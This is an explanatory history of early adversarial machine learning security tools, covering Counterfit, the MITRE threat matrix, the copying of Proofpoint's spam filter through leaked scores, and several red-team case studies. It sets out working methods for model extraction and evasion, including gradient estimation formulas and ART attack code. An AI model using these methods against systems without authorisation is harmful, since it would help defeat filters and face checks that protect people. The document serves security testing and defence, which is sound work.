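# Counterfit, the MITRE ATLAS plugins and early security tools for attacking machine learning, 2019–2022

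## Attacks on machine learning, research libraries and security red teams before 2022

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. A spam filter, for instance, learns from thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. Researchers had been publishing ways to fool such programs since the early 2000s, mostly for other researchers. Between 2019 and 2022, Microsoft, MITRE (an American non-profit research organisation) and the AI Village (a group that runs events at the DEF CON hacker conference) tried to make those attacks usable by ordinary security testers. They produced Counterfit, a command-line tool from Microsoft; ATLAS, a MITRE catalogue of attacks on AI systems; plugins for CALDERA, MITRE's software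 for rehearsing attacks; and several public contests.

### Five kinds of attack

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might swap words in an advertisement until the filter lets it through. The altered message is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first such examples against spam filters to 2004. Researchers later misled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers and face recognition with printed glasses frames.

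In extraction, or model stealing, the attacker sends a model chosen inputs and uses its outputs to train a copy. A competitor of a paid plant-identification app could send it thousands of photographs, save the identifications and train a free version on the photographs and identifications.

Two further attacks target the training data. Inversion reconstructs a representation of that data from a model's outputs. For example, someone who knows only an employee's name might recover a blurred likeness of the employee's face from the face recognition model that controls an office door lock. Membership inference determines only whether a given record was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with one disease, confirming that a neighbour's record was among them reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions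 on examples they were trained on.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data or the training process to corrupt the resulting model. For example, spammers can open hundreds of mail accounts and mark their own messages "not spam" so that the next version of the filter learns to accept them.

For a security tester, the practical difference between these attacks is what each one requires. Pearce, who led a red team at Microsoft at the time, and Severi compared them on this basis in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2021 talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference. Poisoning requires access to the training process, which an outsider seldom has. Evasion requires a starting sample and the freedom to modify it, and inversion requires outputs that include confidence scores. Extraction requires only some data and the ability to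 send inputs and read outputs. Pearce and Severi recommended using it "all the time" because it gives testers a copy of the model that they can attack on their own machines without sending anything more to the owner. Adversarial examples that fool the copy often fool the original too, which researchers call transferability.

### Access and the cost of queries

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and each input with its output is one query. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) divides black-box attacks by whether the model returns a confidence score for each class ("cat 85%, dog 15%") or only the predicted class, called a hard label ("cat").

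With the internals in hand, an attacker can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows, for every pixel of an image, how the model's error would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, needs one such calculation:

$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $J$ the model's error and $\varepsilon$ the size of the change. Every pixel changes by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error. The attacker does this on their own computer and sends the target only the finished image.

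Without the internals, the attacker has to measure the slope instead of calculating it, by nudging the image and watching the score. InceptionV3, a standard image classifier, takes in 268,203 numbers per picture, so testing them one at a time would cost over a quarter of a million queries for a single step. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged all the pixels together in random directions $u_i$:

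$$g \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P(y_t \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(y_t \mid x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

$P(y_t \mid \cdot)$ is the score for the wrong class that the attacker wants, $\sigma$ is the size of the nudge, and each of the $n$ directions requires two queries. Directions that raise the score get more weight in the sum, which gives a rough gradient with far fewer queries.

This method fails when the model returns only a hard label, because a tiny change to the image almost never changes the predicted class and the difference in the brackets is almost always zero. Ilyas and colleagues instead built a substitute score by adding random noise to the image many times and recording how often the model returned the target label. Each score takes a batch of queries, and each gradient estimate takes many scores, so the number of queries per estimate is the batch size multiplied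 by the number of scores.

Their experiment on InceptionV3 measured how the attack performed as the attacker saw less of the model's output. With all the scores visible, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its score, it succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624. With only the label, it succeeded on 90% with a median of 2.7 million. These were targeted attacks, in which the model had to assign the image to one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any wrong answer.

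Queries cost money and take time. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image filter that charged $2.40 or more per thousand predictions. At that price, the label-only attack would cost about $6,500 for one picture, compared with less than $30 with full scores. Chen and colleagues give Google's limit for its image service as 1,800 requests a minute, at which rate 2.7 million queries take 25 hours. Chen and colleagues also point out that an operator may treat many near-identical images as fraud and block them. Researchers therefore test attacks under a query budget, which *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines as the number of queries per input after which an attack counts as a failure.

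Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump algorithm needed far fewer queries than earlier label-only methods. Among attacks that can see scores, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) cut the average number of queries by a factor of 1.8 to 3 compared with the previous best. New label-only methods were still appearing years later, among them *ADBA* (2024).

### The research libraries

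Early attack papers often came with no code, or with code for only one model-building framework, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. Researchers from Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and elsewhere began CleverHans, a Python library, in 2016 to make comparisons between papers more reliable. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) point out in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that when a model survives an attack, the model may be robust or the attack may have been badly programmed. Standard versions of each attack remove that doubt. CleverHans dealt mainly with images. To run an attack, a user wrapped a model in a small Python class, created an attack object, called its `generate()` function and evaluated the result in TensorFlow. The library came without test data, so users had to find and prepare their own.

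*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) followed from the University of Tübingen. It also worked chiefly with images but connected to six frameworks. The user gave an attack a model, an input and its correct label, and could also choose what counted as success and how to measure the size of the change to the input. Foolbox then searched for the smallest change that worked, tuning many of the attack's settings automatically. It already sorted attacks by whether they needed the model's gradients, its scores or only its decision.

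IBM Research's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, was broader. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, cover decision trees and other older kinds of model as well as neural networks, tables of data as well as images, and defences and poisoning detection as well as evasion. A minimal attack on a PyTorch image classifier looks roughly like this:

```python
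from art.classifiers import PyTorchClassifier
from art.attacks import FastGradientMethod

classifier = PyTorchClassifier(model=net, loss=loss_fn, optimizer=opt,
                               input_shape=(3, 224, 224), nb_classes=1000,
                               clip_values=(0, 1))
attack = FastGradientMethod(classifier, eps=0.03)
altered = attack.generate(x=images)
```

The last two lines are the attack. The lines above them describe the model, and `net` is the model itself, loaded into the memory of the user's computer. ART also had a `BlackBoxClassifier`, which didn't require the model to be loaded there. It accepted any Python function that took inputs and returned predictions, but the user had to write that function.

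Attacks on text needed different methods from attacks on images, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. TextAttack, a library from the University of Virginia and MIT, built each attack from four parts: a goal, constraints on what could change, a way of changing the text and a search method. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film-review classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence. The library had its own command line, so users could run any of 16 published attacks on any of 82 supplied models without writing Python. To attack their own model, they had to provide an object that took a list of strings and returned an array of scores.

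Pearce and Severi include AugLy, from Facebook's parent company Meta, in their list of tools, but it hardly belongs with the others because it does not search for weaknesses. It contains over 100 edits to images, text, audio and video. In *AugLy*, Papakipos and Bitton (2022) modelled these on what people do on social media, such as pasting an emoji over a picture, turning it into a meme or slipping invisible characters into a sentence. Each function call makes one edit. AugLy needs no model, so the user has to send the results to the target and see what happens.

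The table gives the size of the four libraries that do search. The figures were recorded in January 2026 and come from *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026). Stars are bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub and measure attention more than use.

| Library | First code | Attacks | Defences | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
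| CleverHans | 2016 | 18 | 1 | 6,402 |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 55 | 0 | 2,936 |
| ART | 2017 | 74 | 37 | 5,784 |
| TextAttack | 2019 | 16 | 0 | 3,348 |

Of these four, only ART had received any change to its main code in the previous 180 days. Evasion made up 89.1% of the attacks supported by the 28 tools in the study, so a tester interested in extraction or membership inference had far fewer attacks to choose from.

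### Penetration testers, Metasploit and ATT&CK

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems, within an agreed scope and number of days, and report the results. A red team attacks its own organisation's or a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Red teams usually have more time and freedom than penetration testers, and may try to reach one target, such as the payroll database, without the defenders noticing.

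Neither job normally involves inventing attacks. Much of the work consists of finding out what a client is running and trying known methods against it, and since 2003 a standard tool for this has been Metasploit, an open-source program that H. D. Moore started and the security company Rapid7 now maintains. Metasploit stores each method as a module. A simple session, which checks a machine for open network ports, goes like this:

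```
use auxiliary/scanner/portscan/tcp
set RHOSTS 10.0.0.5
set PORTS 1-1000
run
```

The first command chooses the module, the next two fill in its options (the address of the target and the ports to try), and the last starts it. The command `show options` lists the options a module has. Modules that break into a machine work the same way, except that the tester also chooses a payload, which is the code that will run on the machine once the break-in succeeds. Only the module's author needs to understand the flaw in detail. A tester who has the target's address and a rough idea of what the module does can run it, and after learning one module can operate thousands of others.

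ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers do, and contains no attack code. MITRE began it in 2013 and published it in 2015, drawing on reports of real intrusions. Each column is a tactic, meaning an attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting in or stealing data. The column lists techniques for reaching that goal, such as phishing to get in. Each technique's entry includes a description, groups that have used it and ways to detect or prevent it. Security teams use the catalogue to describe incidents in common terms, to look for attacks they would fail to notice, and to plan adversary emulation, which tests a system's defences by replaying attackers' known behaviour against it. In 2019 it covered computers, phones and networks, and had no entries for stealing a model or inferring who was in its training data.

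### A model object or a network endpoint

Suppose a tester has five days to examine a client's photo-moderation service, using a web address, a password and a reply that reads "accepted" or "rejected". The libraries start from a model object in memory and a labelled dataset. A second paper on TextAttack's design, also titled *TextAttack* (2020), describes a dataset as a set of pairs, each an input with its correct output. To use ART here, the tester must write code that turns an array of numbers into an image file, sends it, reads the reply and converts it into the array of class scores that ART requires. Pearce and Severi warn that saving the altered picture as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to save space, can erase the alteration.

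*Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), from the security firm SpecterOps, describes an experienced tester's struggle with all this. The author attacked three home-made models that detect disguised scripts written in PowerShell, a Windows command language often used by intruders. The author first tried extraction with hard labels, using 3,000 scripts, but the original models still detected altered samples that the copies classified as harmless. Using probabilities instead of labels seemed likely to produce better copies, but the copies had to be a type of model that the author could not get to work with ART. Both approaches also had a worse problem. ART returned altered measurements of a script, and there was no obvious way to turn those back into a script that ran and still did its job. Photographs avoid this problem because the numbers being altered are the picture itself. NIST describes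 the same obstacle for malicious software and network traffic.

Some researchers doubted that the libraries automated the right attacks. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to a deployed Microsoft product with millions of users. They concluded that cruder attacks than those in the literature were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many of the flaws they found were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, which a library that attacks one model in isolation would miss. But they also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with complete knowledge of the system, so a tool that makes repeated attempts easy would be useful if it could target the whole system.

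On one slide, Pearce and Severi advised testers who wanted to start attacking machine learning to collect data, save every adversarial example and every setting that worked, train their own models and build the infrastructure to run them. They described testers who did all this as ML engineers.

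## The 2019 spam-filter copying attack that preceded Counterfit

Pearce had done much of this work by hand two years earlier, when he and Nick Landers copied a commercial spam filter. At the time, Pearce was a senior consultant and Landers the technical lead at Silent Break Security, a firm that ran red team operations for clients. Pearce had already published posts on mail filters and on machine learning for red teams in 2018, both listed on his author page at NetSPI, a security company.

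Landers and Pearce presented the attack at DerbyCon, an American hacker conference, on 7 September 2019. Their programme entry, *42* (2019), is mostly about using machine learning to help attackers, for instance to recognise the isolated machines on which defenders study suspicious files, and does not mention a spam filter. Two days after the talk, the code appeared in a public repository named Proof Pudding, after the product it attacked, Proofpoint Email Protection. Companies use this product to screen incoming mail before it reaches their own servers.

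### Copying the filter

Proofpoint's filter wrote its spam scores in email headers, lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. In Microsoft's *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, a 2021 podcast episode, Pearce recalled that he could send an email through the filter, get one back and find a number such as 900 in its headers. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the technique relied on bounce messages, the automatic replies that some mail servers send when an address does not exist. These replies carried the scores back to the sender.

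To train a copy, Pearce and Landers needed many emails with scores attached. They used the Enron set, roughly half a million messages from an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A US regulator had made the messages public during its investigation. Pearce said they sent every message through the filter and saved each score. The filter's scores served as the labels, so nobody had to sort the messages into spam and legitimate mail first.

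The headers contained more than one score. According to MITRE, which later added the attack to ATLAS, the two researchers used basic correlation to find the score that best reflected an email's overall safety. They chose `mlxlogscore`, which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails.

They then trained a neural network to predict this score from a "bag of words", which is a count of each word in a message that ignores the order. "Cheap software, cheap licences" becomes cheap 2, software 1, licences 1. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions come close to the scores that the filter gave. With squared error, a common measure of the gap, the task is to find the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

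$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_\theta(b_i) - s_i\right)^2$$

where $b_i$ is the word count of email number $i$, $s_i$ is the filter's score for it and $f_\theta(b_i)$ is the copy's prediction. Nothing in the formula depends on how the real filter works. The copy only has to give similar answers, and may be a quite different kind of program inside.

Next they searched the copy for the words that most influenced the score. MITRE lists "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" among the words that scored well, and "software", "99" and "unsub" among those that scored badly. The bad words are easy to connect with advertising, which often offers software, prices ending in 99 and a link to unsubscribe. "Tyson" is harder to explain, but an attacker can use a word without knowing why it works. Pearce and Landers used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

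MITRE doesn't report the copy's accuracy, how many malicious emails the researchers tried or how far the scores rose, so the case is poor evidence of how reliably the method worked. It is still good evidence that an outsider could copy part of a commercial filter and learn something useful from the copy.

### Why extraction came before evasion

Pearce and Landers wanted to evade the filter, and with a copy of it they could test any number of wordings on their own computer and send only the finished message. If they had instead sent a malicious email to the real filter, read the score, changed a word and sent it again, each attempt would have shown the defender another version, and they would have had to wait for each reply. The emails they sent to build the copy were ordinary office correspondence. Pearce and Severi count this as one advantage of extraction, because the attacker chooses all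 the inputs and none of them has to be an adversarial example.

Copying the filter may not have reduced the number of queries the attacker needed. An alert administrator might notice half a million emails arriving, even if each one looks harmless. But the attacker only has to send them once and can then use the copy to prepare any number of messages, at least until the filter changes. SpecterOps points out that a copy also makes white-box attacks possible, and credits a 2016 paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, with popularising the approach. Microsoft reached a similar view from its own experience, and wrote in 2020 that attackers steal a model mainly as a step towards evading it.

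The leaked scores made the copying much easier. Suppose the filter had revealed only whether it delivered or blocked each message, and had delivered 99% of the Enron emails. A copy could then have reached 99% accuracy by answering "delivered" every time, without learning anything about words. Each reply would have carried about 0.08 bits of information on average, whereas a score between 1 and 999 can carry up to ten. Scores also distinguish harmless emails from one another. If two routine messages score 700 and 900, a difference in wording probably explains the gap.

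Pearce and Severi call a model output "good" for the attacker if it is a label alone, "better" if it includes the label's score and "best" if it gives scores for several classes. They advise testers to look through a system's traffic for numbers in unexpected places, and give Proofpoint's headers as an example.

Pearce and Landers also avoided the SpecterOps author's problem of having to turn altered measurements back into a working script. Their copy of the filter took word counts as input, which anyone writing an email can change by adding or removing words.

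### The scripts and the name Counterfit

Pearce said on the Microsoft podcast that the code for the attack filled about 15 files, depended on several services and was not really repeatable. The attack combined work from different fields. Someone had to send the emails, collect the replies, extract the scores from the headers and match each score to the right message before any machine learning could begin. The research libraries of the time did not help with those steps.

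Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, describe the repository as code for stealing scored datasets and building a "copy-cat model" from them. The repository included the scored data, so a reader could train a copy without sending any emails. A tester examining a different filter would still have had to collect new scores and probably rewrite the collection code.

Pearce met the same problem on a larger scale when he joined Microsoft in 2020. The company's models worked with text, images, audio and other data, while most existing tools supported only one or two of these, and writing a new script for every attack took too long. He built Counterfit for his own work and did not expect it to become popular. It keeps the connecting code for a model in one place and runs published attacks against that model.

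The name comes from the spam filter attack. Programmers often speak of "fitting" a model when they mean training it, and in several Python libraries the command is `fit`. A line that trains a copy of the filter might read:

```python
copy.fit(word_counts, scores)
```

Counterfit is a pun on this word and "counterfeit". To counterfit a model, Pearce explained, is to steal it.

### The CVE and Proofpoint's response

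On 30 March 2020, almost seven months after the talk, the attack received an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public list of security flaws. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) covers Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. It describes the whole sequence, from collecting scores and building a copy to writing emails that receive better scores.

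A CVE number brings a flaw into the routine work of security teams. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that scanning products look up the CVE numbers that apply to the software they find. People usually interpret US government rules requiring agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities as referring to those in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE number. No similar process brought research papers on adversarial machine learning to the people who ran the systems.

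NIST, which maintains the database, first rated the flaw critical, then lowered the rating to low. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, lists NIST's ratings in its change log, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System's scale of 0 to 10. The first, on 2 April 2020, works out at 9.1. On 24 April the entry gained a link to Proofpoint's response, and on 5 May NIST cut the rating to 3.7, the same figure Proofpoint's advisory gives.

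| | 2 April 2020 | 5 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | Low |
| Loss of integrity | High | None |
| Overall score | 9.1 | 3.7 |

The second rating classifies the flaw as a small information leak and gives no weight to the better scores that malicious emails could obtain, although those scores were the purpose of the attack.

Proofpoint considered the danger small for several reasons. The copied engine, MLX, detected only spam, not viruses or other malicious software. Its `mlxlogscore` was an interim figure that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would go out of date. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint said nobody could copy this engine by sending a large batch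 of emails.

These points weaken MITRE's conclusion that Pearce and Landers bypassed the filter. MITRE describes an improvement in a score, and if Proofpoint is right about the interim figure, an email with a better score might still have gone to the spam folder. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, goes further and says the emails went undetected, but it gives no numbers either. Proofpoint did not, however, deny that outsiders could copy the engine. It listed all versions of the product as affected and, in its severity rating, classified the report as confirmed and the attack code as functional.

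Proofpoint's advisory offered no patch but recommended that customers turn on a feature that rejects mail to non-existent addresses, which would stop the bounce messages. Customers could also stop adding the header with the scores, which Proofpoint said had no effect on how well the filter worked.

Lohn and Hoffman (2022) write in *Securing AI* that vendors commonly leave customers to remedy flaws in machine learning, because the vendors often have no complete fix. They cite a competition to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples, in which the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62% and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Proofpoint's customers had a much easier choice, since they could hide the scores with almost no downside. Someone could still copy a filter by watching which messages got through, but much more slowly.

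The CVE system had no good category for the flaw. NIST first filed it under "improper input validation" and in 2021 moved it to "incorrect comparison", but neither describes a filter that exposes its scores. Spring and colleagues found only one entry on adversarial machine learning in the companion list of weakness types, and it covered altered inputs, not stolen models.

### Microsoft's claim of a first

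When Microsoft and MITRE launched a threat matrix for machine learning later in 2020, Microsoft cited that year's "first CVE for an ML component in a commercial system" as a sign that attacks were increasing. Microsoft did not name the product, but the description and date fit the Proofpoint entry. The example is weak evidence of rising attacks because the attackers were two security consultants who published their own work.

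The word "first" is also open to question. Programming errors in machine learning libraries, such as a memory error in TensorFlow, already had CVE numbers, but these flaws were in the surrounding code and not in a trained model. Spring and colleagues suggest that CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in the Face ID face recognition system that unlocks Apple's phones, may be a CVE for a trained model, since Apple said it had fixed the problem by improving Face ID's machine learning models. Apple released no details that would confirm this or rule it out.

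In the same sentence, Microsoft mentioned a warning from the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, that attackers could cause arbitrary errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The warning never received a CVE number. Spring and colleagues, from the university institute that houses the group, concluded that the rules favoured giving it one, but several of the group's analysts disagreed. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there was no vendor to fix it, and many organisations require their staff to promptly repair every flaw that has a CVE number. Proofpoint's filter did have a vendor, and its customers had a setting they could change.

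## The 2020 interviews with 28 organisations and the MITRE threat matrix

Proofpoint sells security products, so it had staff who could assess a report about a copied spam filter and tell customers which setting to change. Few other organisations that used machine learning were ready to do the same for their own models, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), which drew on interviews with 28 organisations. The eight researchers all worked at Microsoft, and their paper led to the catalogue of attacks that MITRE now runs as ATLAS.

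### Who answered

Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized. Cybersecurity companies formed the largest group, with ten, followed by five healthcare and four government organisations. Fields such as publishing, agriculture and food processing had one each. Sixteen organisations built their models with frameworks such as TensorFlow, ten rented machine learning services from companies such as Amazon and Google, and two wrote everything themselves.

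At each organisation, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the organisation's computers. In some organisations, one person did both jobs. The team reported one answer per organisation and didn't explain how it handled disagreements between the developer and the security specialist.

The sample left out startups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. The team also chose organisations that had already invested heavily in machine learning, and most worked in security-sensitive fields, so if anything they should have been better prepared than a typical company.

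### "25 of 28" and the vote on attacks

People usually quote the figure in the paper's introduction, that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The findings section gives 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The accompanying table has 22 "no" answers and three "yes" answers, but to a slightly different question, whether the organisation secured its systems at all.

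The introduction's figure of 25 of 28 seems to include the three missing answers as "no". This hardly changes the percentage, which is 89% for 25 of 28 and 88% for 22 of 25. Even if all three organisations that did not answer had the tools, 79% of the sample would still have lacked them. But "25 of 28" overstates how many said they lacked the tools. Microsoft repeated the figure when launching the threat matrix and called all 28 "businesses", although four were government bodies. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported that three of the 28 thought they had the tools, which agrees with the table but leaves out the three that did not answer.

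The team also read out a list of 11 attacks and asked each organisation which one would affect it most.

| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Five other attacks | 0 |

A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a particular sticker on a road sign. The votes add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack. The table of organisation types also adds up to 29, and it lists 23 organisations in security-sensitive fields while the text gives 22. Perhaps the team counted one organisation twice. Poisoning led by four votes, so it would still rank first if such a mistake were corrected, but the order of the attacks below model stealing is not reliable.

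Adversarial examples got two votes, although most of the attacks in the research libraries were of this kind. Companies voted for the attacks that worried them, while the libraries reflected what academics liked to study, and neither measures how often attacks happened. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, so many were choosing from a list of attacks they had barely heard of.

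Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked high among the organisations' concerns because people remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, so anyone with a Twitter account could influence its training, which is not true of most models. A group of users fed it abuse until it became abusive too, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. A financial technology company told the interviewers that it feared something similar would happen to the system that recommended products to its customers.

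The paper's summary of the vote seems inconsistent with the table. It ranks privacy breaches as organisations' top concern, but the two attacks that expose training data, inversion and membership inference, got seven votes in total, three fewer than poisoning.

All 28 organisations agreed that the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was far more worried about malicious software and targeted phishing. Many analysts wrongly assumed that frameworks from companies as big as Google and Facebook must already resist such attacks. Organisations that rented their models tended to expect the provider to deal with the problem.

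### From a request to a matrix

Siva Kumar and colleagues noted what was missing for machine learning at each of the usual stages of securing software. The first missing item was a searchable collection of attacks. They wanted researchers who found a new attack on machine learning to register it in ATT&CK, so that security analysts would see it alongside the attacks they already looked up there.

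On 22 October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. According to MITRE, 11 other organisations took part, including IBM, Nvidia, Airbus, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and the universities of Toronto and Cardiff. The matrix was separate from ATT&CK but had the same layout, so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. Dark Reading reported that a survey by the University of California, Berkeley, and the security company McAfee had just found that more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK.

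Microsoft wrote the matrix mainly for security analysts, not for the people who built models. *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the project's documentation, explains that the columns are tactics and the entries are techniques, as in ATT&CK. Some entries came directly from ATT&CK, and others were new.

| Column | Examples of techniques |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Read papers and press releases to learn about the model; collect data like that used to train it |
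| Initial access | Log in with someone's account (from ATT&CK); send phishing messages (from ATT&CK); tamper with a supplier's data or models |
| Execution | Get the victim to run a model file that contains malicious code |
| Persistence | Change an account's permissions to keep access (from ATT&CK); plant a backdoored model |
| Model evasion | Alter an input; poison the training data |
| Exfiltration | Copy a model through its public interface; take the model file from insecure storage |
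| Impact | Encrypt files and demand a ransom (from ATT&CK); cause errors until people stop trusting the model |

The entries from ATT&CK kept their original wording, so the one on phishing does not mention machine learning. The columns, however, had narrower meanings. "Persistence", which in ATT&CK means keeping access to a company's network, in the matrix means keeping access to the machine learning part of that network.

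Putting both kinds of technique in one table let analysts follow an attack that used both. For example, a thief who wants a hospital's model for reading X-rays could copy it by extraction, or phish an engineer's password and download the file. A data scientist might think only of the extraction, and a network specialist only of the password.

According to its documentation, the matrix included only known techniques and did not prescribe defences or rank the risks. A manager who could fix only one weakness therefore could not use the matrix to choose which one.

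### The attack on an Azure service

One of the case studies published with the matrix describes an exercise in which Microsoft's own staff attacked an internal service on Azure, its cloud computing platform. Their aim was to disrupt the service. The project's *Case Studies Page* gives the steps, which move through the columns like this:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The team gathered information about the model. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) adds that this information came from open sources.
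2. **Initial access.** The team used a valid account, which let them find the model file and the training data.
3. **Exfiltration.** The original account does not list this step, but a later version of the case, which AVID reproduces, says the team took data out of the system.
4. **Model evasion, offline.** With the model in their possession, they searched methodically for inputs that it would misclassify.
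5. **Execution and model evasion, online.** They sent those inputs to the real service through an interface that was open to them.
6. **Impact.** The service made the errors they had prepared, and the team achieved its goal.

The second step made the rest much easier, because it turned a black-box attack into a white-box one. The team could test inputs on their own copy first and send the service only the ones that worked.

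Because the attack relied on an account, the defenders also had more chances to stop it. They could have restricted which accounts could read the model file, or set an alarm for when someone copied it. Neither measure requires much knowledge of machine learning. Jonathan Spring of Carnegie Mellon University told Dark Reading at the launch that organisations could check for attacks on the system around a model without really understanding how the model worked.

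Microsoft ran a second exercise on a product for running AI on devices outside its data centres. The team did not need an account. It took a publicly available version of the model and built a system that kept making changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, until the model got it wrong. The product also got the altered image wrong. Apart from reconnaissance, every step was specific to machine learning.

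Neither case study cites a published report. Microsoft did not disclose what the Azure service did, how the team obtained the account, or how many of the altered inputs succeeded, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the attack was.

### Real systems, mostly friendly attackers

Microsoft described the matrix as "grounded in real attacks" and said that it and MITRE had checked that the techniques worked against production systems. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed AI research at MITRE, argued that red teams should start from real incidents because they would make no progress if they tried to imagine every possible weakness.

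A technique can work against a real system even if no criminal has used it. A later revision of the *Case Studies Page* lists 11 cases, and in eight of them the attackers were researchers, security consultants or a company's own red team. These eight cases include the two Microsoft exercises and the copying of Proofpoint's spam filter. In another, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, copied commercial translation services, then used the copies to find sentences that made Google Translate produce vulgar language or leave out text.

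Two of the eight case studies hardly count as attacks on machine learning. In one, a security researcher got into the code and cloud storage of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, because a badly configured server let anyone register an account. According to the case study, the researcher used no adversarial machine learning. In the other, researchers rebuilt GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had so far released only in smaller versions. They worked from public documentation and didn't need access to OpenAI's systems.

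In the three remaining cases, the attackers seem to have meant harm. One is Tay. In another, someone uploaded many altered copies of some ransomware to a site where security companies share suspicious files, and several companies' products began to label the copies as ransomware even though most would not run. In the last, fraudsters animated photographs of their victims to make them blink, then fed the video into a phone in place of the camera's picture to pass a face recognition check. MITRE (2023) later put the losses from an attack on a tax authority's face recognition system at more than $77 million.

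These attackers typed abuse, animated photographs and ran a program that scrambles code. Nothing in the three accounts suggests that they trained a copy of a model or calculated a gradient. The case studies are therefore good evidence that skilled people could break real systems with methods from the research literature, but much weaker evidence that criminals were doing so. At the launch, MITRE's Charles Clancy similarly said that people often overstated the risks of AI, and pointed out that squirrels were the greatest threat to the electricity grid.

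### Raff, Benaroch and Farris's objection

The most detailed criticism came from Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. A robust model is hard for attackers to fool. Training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues asked when robustness justifies the extra computation and lost accuracy.

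Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy and $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. A mistake on a normal input costs $c_n$, and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on normal inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

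$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = (1-A+z)\left[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\right]$$

The left side is the harm from the ordinary model's mistakes, and the right side is the harm from the robust model's. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the equation reduces to $z = Ap$. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model may lose no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The winning entry in the competition that Lohn and Hoffman described lost 17 points. By this formula, that loss would be worthwhile only if more than a fifth of all inputs were attacks.

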